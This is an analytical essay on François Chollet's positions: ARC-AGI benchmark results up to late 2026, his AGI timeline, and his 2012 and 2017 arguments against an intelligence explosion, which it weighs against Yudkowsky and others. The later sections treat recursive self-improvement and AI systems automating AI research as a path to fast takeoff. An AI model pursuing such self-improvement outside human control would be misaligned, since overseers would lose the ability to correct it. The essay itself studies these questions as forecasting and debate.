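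These lifetimes somewhat exaggerate the acceleration, because few researchers worked on the first version for most of its life. Knoop told Patel that very few of the people he asked had heard of it. By 2025 the leading labs were using ARC scores in their announcements.

Smaller systems have caught up as well. Entries in the ARC Prize contest have to run offline on limited hardware. The best of them scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). A year later, four teams had passed the 85% threshold for the Grand Prize, and Yi-Chia Chen's system led with 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Knoop had said in 2024 that he expected the 85% target to take years. It took about two and a half years, on a harder set of puzzles than the one he meant.

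ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of allowed actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The scoring compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number taken by people playing for the first time, so it rewards efficient learning, which is what Chollet means by intelligence. Models did terribly at first. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score had risen only to 7.78% by July.

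Part of the trouble was the standard test setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 scored about three times as high when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next and compress long histories. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted in this way. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100% in November. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with about 80% (published figures are 79% and 81.2%).

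Constantin (2026) drew attention to the gap between the two scores in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, but the headline goes too far. The adapted setup gives the model no information about the games. It only lets the model remember its own thinking from one move to the next, as the people who set the human baseline could. ARC Prize keeps the standard setup on the grounds that it treats all companies' models alike and that a future AGI should be able to cope with it.

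The efficiency result is more awkward for Chollet. ARC Prize had expected even models that could finish the games to need many more actions than people. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The run still cost around $17,000, and the model had learned beforehand from far more data than any person has, which Chollet's definition also counts. But ARC-AGI-3 was built to measure learning a new game in few moves, and the model beat people at that.

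Astra's method gives Chollet some support. Astra turned each game into compact symbolic notes, using its own shorthand for the rules, the positions of objects and the steps of a plan. Zeng and colleagues had earlier reported 99% on the public games, a result ARC Prize has not verified. They had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. This approach closely resembles the program synthesis Chollet has advocated for years. But Astra got its near-perfect score on hidden games without anyone building that procedure around it.

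Chollet had expected ARC-AGI-3 to last longer. In February 2026, a month before its release, he wrote on X that he thought it would take about a year to saturate, and that scores would rise fast if big labs targeted it directly. He reviewed a draft of ARC Prize's report on Astra, in which ARC Prize calls the model "a noticeable step-function change" and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

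### Did he move the goalposts?

Critics often accuse AI sceptics of making the definition of AGI stricter whenever a model gets close to meeting it. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* made this charge in September 2026 against the "independent parties" who rejected the claim that AGI had arrived, using Marcus as its example. The charge also seems to fit Chollet, whose organization has responded to each high score with a new test.

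He has a good defence on the central point. He told Patel before o3 existed that a system that solved ARC would not necessarily be AGI. In the same conversation he said that ARC had flaws and that a second version was coming, and ARC Prize says it had been working on that version since 2022. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer to work on the third version, ARC-AGI-3, likewise said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that saturating it would not mean AGI, but that people could be confident AGI had not arrived as long as the test was unsolved. A test like that can only rule AGI out, so you would expect it to be replaced once models pass.

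The charge applies better to what Chollet said about progress. He had agreed that a score of 80% within a year would quite possibly put LLMs on track for AGI. When o3 reached that score, he credited a new architecture rather than LLMs, and then said that passing ARC showed rather little. He did not say that o3 had met the condition he had accepted six months earlier, or explain why it hadn't.

His test for AGI also has a weakness. In the o3 post he wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". Failing to think of such a task doesn't prove that none exists, so a determined sceptic could keep looking forever. Still, we can watch whether such tasks get harder to find. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will target invention, with tasks that require new ideas rather than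 the application of known ones. It isn't yet clear how hard people will find them. If most people can't do them either, ARC Prize will have moved away from the tasks Chollet's test depends on, and it will matter a lot whether it did so by choice or because such tasks had become too hard to find.

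## When does he expect AGI, and why no intelligence explosion?

Chollet expects AGI around 2030, several years sooner than he once did. He has argued since 2012 that an AI able to improve itself would not cause an intelligence explosion. He had good reasons to expect AGI sooner, but they make his case against an explosion harder to defend.

### How the date moved

In June 2024 he told Patel that LLMs were "more of an off-ramp on the path to AGI" and that OpenAI had set AGI back by "probably like 5-10 years". His reasons were that OpenAI had ended the custom of publishing frontier research, and that excitement about its models had drawn in people and money that could have gone to other ideas. He said that in 2015 or 2016 about a thousand times fewer people worked on AI, yet progress was faster because they explored more directions. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder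 François Chollet*, repeated the remark in TechRadar in October.

The complaint about secrecy has some merit. Knoop added in the same interview that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gave no technical details, whereas the transformer came out of open research. But it is hard to believe that OpenAI delayed AGI by five to ten years. If AGI arrives in 2030, it would otherwise have arrived between 2020 and 2025, and GPT-3, which started much of the excitement, only came out in 2020.

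According to secondhand accounts, Chollet cut his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five in August 2025. He credited progress in test-time adaptation, of the kind he had seen in o3. This is awkward for his "off-ramp" claim, because o3 came from further training of a language model, the approach he had told researchers to leave.

He discussed the date again in March 2026, in Y Combinator's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*. Summify's *François Chollet*, an automatic summary of the interview, gives his estimate as 2030, around the time of ARC-AGI-6 or 7. Automatic summaries tend to omit hedges, and other accounts have him saying 2030 or the early 2030s. Either way, his estimate has hardly changed since August 2025. It also fits ARC Prize's recent pace of about one new version a year, at which the sixth would come out in 2029 and the seventh in 2030.

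According to the same summary, his company Ndea is trying to replace deep learning's smooth curves with short symbolic programs, and he gives this roughly a 10% to 15% chance of success. His 2030 estimate therefore can't rest mainly on his own approach. He must think someone else will probably reach AGI, perhaps by building on the language models he called an off-ramp.

### The 2012 model

Chollet doubted an intelligence explosion before he doubted language models, and he first expressed those doubts mathematically. In *The Singularity is not coming*, he imagined an AI that does AI research and builds each discovery into itself. Its accumulated knowledge makes it faster, but each discovery matters less than the one before, because the most important ones come first. In his notation, K sets the scale of the impact, f_i is the factor by which impact shrinks with each discovery, f_t is the speed-up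 from knowledge, and ΔT is the time the first discovery takes.

```
Impact of discovery N  =  K / f_i^N
Time for discovery N   =  ΔT / (f_t × total impact so far)
Rate of progress       =  impact / time
```

The total impact can never exceed K / (f_i − 1), however many discoveries the AI makes. Its speed therefore levels off while the impact of each discovery keeps shrinking, and the rate of progress tends to zero. Here is what happens when K is 1, f_i and f_t are both 2, and the first discovery takes a year:

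| Discovery | Time needed | Impact | Impact per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2nd | 1 year | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3rd | 8 months | 0.125 | 0.19 |
| 5th | 6.4 months | 0.031 | 0.059 |
| 10th | 6 months | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The conclusion that self-improvement fizzles out depends on how the speed-up works. Chollet describes an explosion in which every discovery cuts the time to the next by a factor of f_t, but his formula applies that factor only once. If it compounds, as his description suggests, the rate of progress scales as (f_t / f_i)^N. With f_t at 3 and f_i at 2, progress is about 58 times faster after ten discoveries. If f_t is below f_i, progress slows down. Whether discoveries speed up research faster than they become harder to make is an empirical question, and Chollet acknowledged that someone would still have to gather data to test the model.

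The compounding version isn't realistic either. After ten discoveries the next one would take about nine minutes, which is too short to train and test a large model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research organization Forethought, shows more generally that growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the time to complete each feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. This makes such growth harder to achieve than recent models borrowed from economics would suggest. But the paper also identifies growth that is faster than exponential and never becomes infinite, which would still be far more than Chollet expects.

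A second problem is that Chollet based his claim that impact shrinks exponentially on a simulation that doesn't show this. In the simulation, a series of researchers each had 100 points of effort to use on a pool of 100 possible discoveries of random difficulty and impact. On average, the first researcher contributed 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. In an exponential decline, each would contribute the same fraction of the one before, but the second contributed 61% less than the first and the third only 21% less than the second. The figures are much closer to a square-root law, in which four researchers achieve twice as much as one, and his random pool implies such a law for the early researchers. If impact declined like that, the AI in his model would progress at a steady rate until the pool ran low, because its growing speed would offset the falling impact.

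Chollet's concession that progress could be "locally exponential" at the start is also more significant than it looks. If each discovery matters only 1% less than the last (f_i is 1.01) and everything else in his formula stays the same, the rate of progress rises about fifty-fold in under four years. It takes a little over six years to fall back to where it started, and by then the AI has accumulated about a hundred times the impact of its first discovery. People living through this would probably call it an explosion, even though Chollet could truthfully call it stagnation in the long run.

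He also conceded that the AI's progress could be linear or "even better" if its computing power grew exponentially. This concession matters more today because AI companies have been expanding their computing power at roughly that pace for years, so his prediction of stagnation doesn't apply to them.

### The 2017 essay and the replies

In an essay five years later, Chollet relied less on equations and more on arguments about what intelligence is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered it almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

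Chollet wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. He argued that human intelligence is specialized in being human, and that a newborn human brain might not last long in an octopus's body. Yudkowsky replied that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds without any patterns, where a thousand heads in a row don't help you predict the next toss. In a world with patterns, he argued, one mind can be good at a huge range of problems, which is why people have been able to walk on the Moon. Yudkowsky was right about the theorem, because it limits what a mind can do across every imaginable universe, and an AI doesn't need to work in all of them.

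Chollet next argued that intelligence is not what limits people's achievements. People with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world, and most don't solve great problems. In *François Chollet*, a 2019 interview, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Einstein might have remained a patent clerk if he hadn't met the right problem at the right time. He said that when one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck. Yudkowsky answered that human brains are all very similar, so the differences between people tell us little about what a very different mind could do. The smartest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket, for example, doesn't show that humans can't reach the Moon.

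He also asked readers to imagine AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but use computers of ordinary speed. Slow experiments would hold them back, so progress might be only 50 times faster. The figure is a guess, but this is a better reply than the one about chimpanzees, because here he accepts that bottlenecks exist and considers how much they would slow progress.

Chollet's main evidence against an intelligence explosion was science, which is already a self-improving system because it produces technology that speeds up science. Yet he told Fridman that when Michael Nielsen had experts rate the significance of discoveries over time, the graph was flat, even though the number of scientists had grown exponentially. He attributed this to "exponential friction", meaning that researchers have more to learn before they can contribute, more colleagues to coordinate with and more expensive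 experiments to run.

Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent science had not sped up, though he blamed bureaucracy. He rejected the wider claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially in practice, citing a graph of world GDP. GDP growth does refute that claim, but it doesn't show that research gets exponential results from fixed resources, since the economy also grew by adding people and machines. Yudkowsky's more useful point was that every new scientist has to start learning from scratch, whereas a computer can copy what another has learned. Much of the friction Chollet described comes from training and coordinating people, and it should be weaker for copies of one model.

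Chollet then argued that future superhuman AIs, "developed collectively over centuries", could not develop AI greater than themselves any more than an individual human can, because it takes a whole civilization to build an AI. Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which went beyond everything people had learned about Go after playing against itself for three days. One system can therefore outdo civilization on at least one problem. Go is an unusually easy case because it has fixed rules and instant results, while AI research needs slow experiments on expensive chips. But Chollet told Fridman that something like an explosion was probably possible "to some extent" in a single field. If AI research is such a field, he has conceded most of what his opponents need to argue for an intelligence explosion.

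The computer scientist Boaz Barak was more sympathetic. On his blog, *Windows on Theory*, he agreed that intelligence alone rarely gives people great influence, and he disliked discussing algorithms as if they were a new species. But he thought science had been accelerating, because scientists use each advance to make more. He wrote that even a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it were large and fast enough.

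In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues independently against an intelligence explosion. Like Chollet, he argues that good ideas get harder to find and that bottlenecks slow growth, but his case doesn't depend on denying that general intelligence exists. He cites economists' estimates that keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips came to require about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This is better evidence than Chollet's simulation, although it concerns human researchers, who were expensive to add.

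### What the results of 2026 can show

AI systems can now do some AI research. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents had a big advantage because all ten failures were measurable, so they could see at once whether an idea had worked. The experiment didn't test whether agents can choose what to measure, which is a large part of research.

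*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a report that estimates AI's effect on a whole company's progress. The report is by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as would previously have taken two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Without that help, the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one. METR stressed that the estimate was very uncertain. Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence, so outsiders can't check it properly.

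Even if the estimate is exactly right, a doubling is consistent with both sides' theories. It could be the first step of an explosion or the "locally exponential" stretch that Chollet allowed for. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the models built at this faster pace speed up research by even more, which one year's figure can't show.

People also still run the process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes progress from chatbots that wrote short snippets of code to agents that edit whole files, and treats systems that fully build their own successors as a further step. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warned in September 2026 against reading a chart of Anthropic's automation as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. He expects AI to take over any work that people can specify as a task, but people would still do the essential, hard-to-define work in between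 and so remain a bottleneck. He compared this with software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but deliver only moderately faster.

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) makes an argument close to Chollet's, that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff. Yet Lambert also expected at least a year of rapid progress, so one can accept Chollet's argument about bottlenecks without expecting slow progress in the near future.

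Patel has moved the other way. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he said he expected superintelligence by 2030, which he called "a wild claim". Earlier in the year he would have put it most of a decade away, and AI's rapid advance in mathematics was a major reason for the change. His new view carries some weight because he had spent the previous year and a half arguing that models' poor ability to learn on the job held them back. In a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert. His median date for full automation was 2040. Informed people disagree widely, and these forecasts are not evidence about who is right.

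To refute Chollet's main claim, several generations of AI would each have to build a better successor in less time than the last, using roughly the same amount of computing power, with no sign that the gains were shrinking. Companies are unlikely to hold their computing power steady, but researchers can estimate how much of each improvement came from better algorithms. Chollet's 2017 answer about superhuman AI is easier to refute, because a single superhuman system that designed a better one without human help would be enough.

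A slowdown in AI progress would support Chollet's view if it came while AI was doing most of the research and computing power was still growing. If progress slowed only because companies stopped buying chips, both sides could say they had expected it.

### Do these views fit together?

Chollet's forecast of AGI in 2030 is hard to reconcile with his view that superhuman AI would be "developed collectively over centuries". He could reply that those centuries include past science and engineering, and the essay does stress how much AI owes to knowledge that civilization has built up over thousands of years. He could also reply that AGI is not yet superhuman. But a system that learns as efficiently as a person, runs in thousands of copies and never has to sleep would probably not take centuries to become superhuman, so he needs a strong reason to expect AGI by 2030 and superhuman AI much later.

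Chollet has dropped the claim that there is no general intelligence, or at least stopped talking as if he believed it. In 2019 he told Fridman that all intelligence is specialized but has some degree of generality. In June 2024 he told Patel that people "have general intelligence", which is much closer to Yudkowsky's position than to Chollet's own in 2017.

Chollet also seems to have changed his mind about what limits people. In 2017 he wrote that the bottleneck was our environment, not our brain. In 2024 he told Patel that differences in intelligence are mostly genetic and that no amount of training data would turn an unintelligent person into Einstein. He said this showed the need for a better architecture. If better architecture matters that much, an AI that could improve its own architecture could gain a lot by doing so.

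His latest reported views go further in this direction. According to Summify, Ndea prioritizes recursive self-improvement and aims to remove people from the process of continuous improvement. This is consistent with his statement to Fridman that recursive self-improvement is "absolutely a real thing" but typically doesn't explode, though he is now trying to build the kind of system he had expected to stagnate. He also thinks the core of an AGI might be under 10,000 lines of code, working on a large store of knowledge. Today's coding agents could read a program of that length in minutes and propose changes to any part of it, so almost all the friction he predicts would have to come from testing whether the changes worked.
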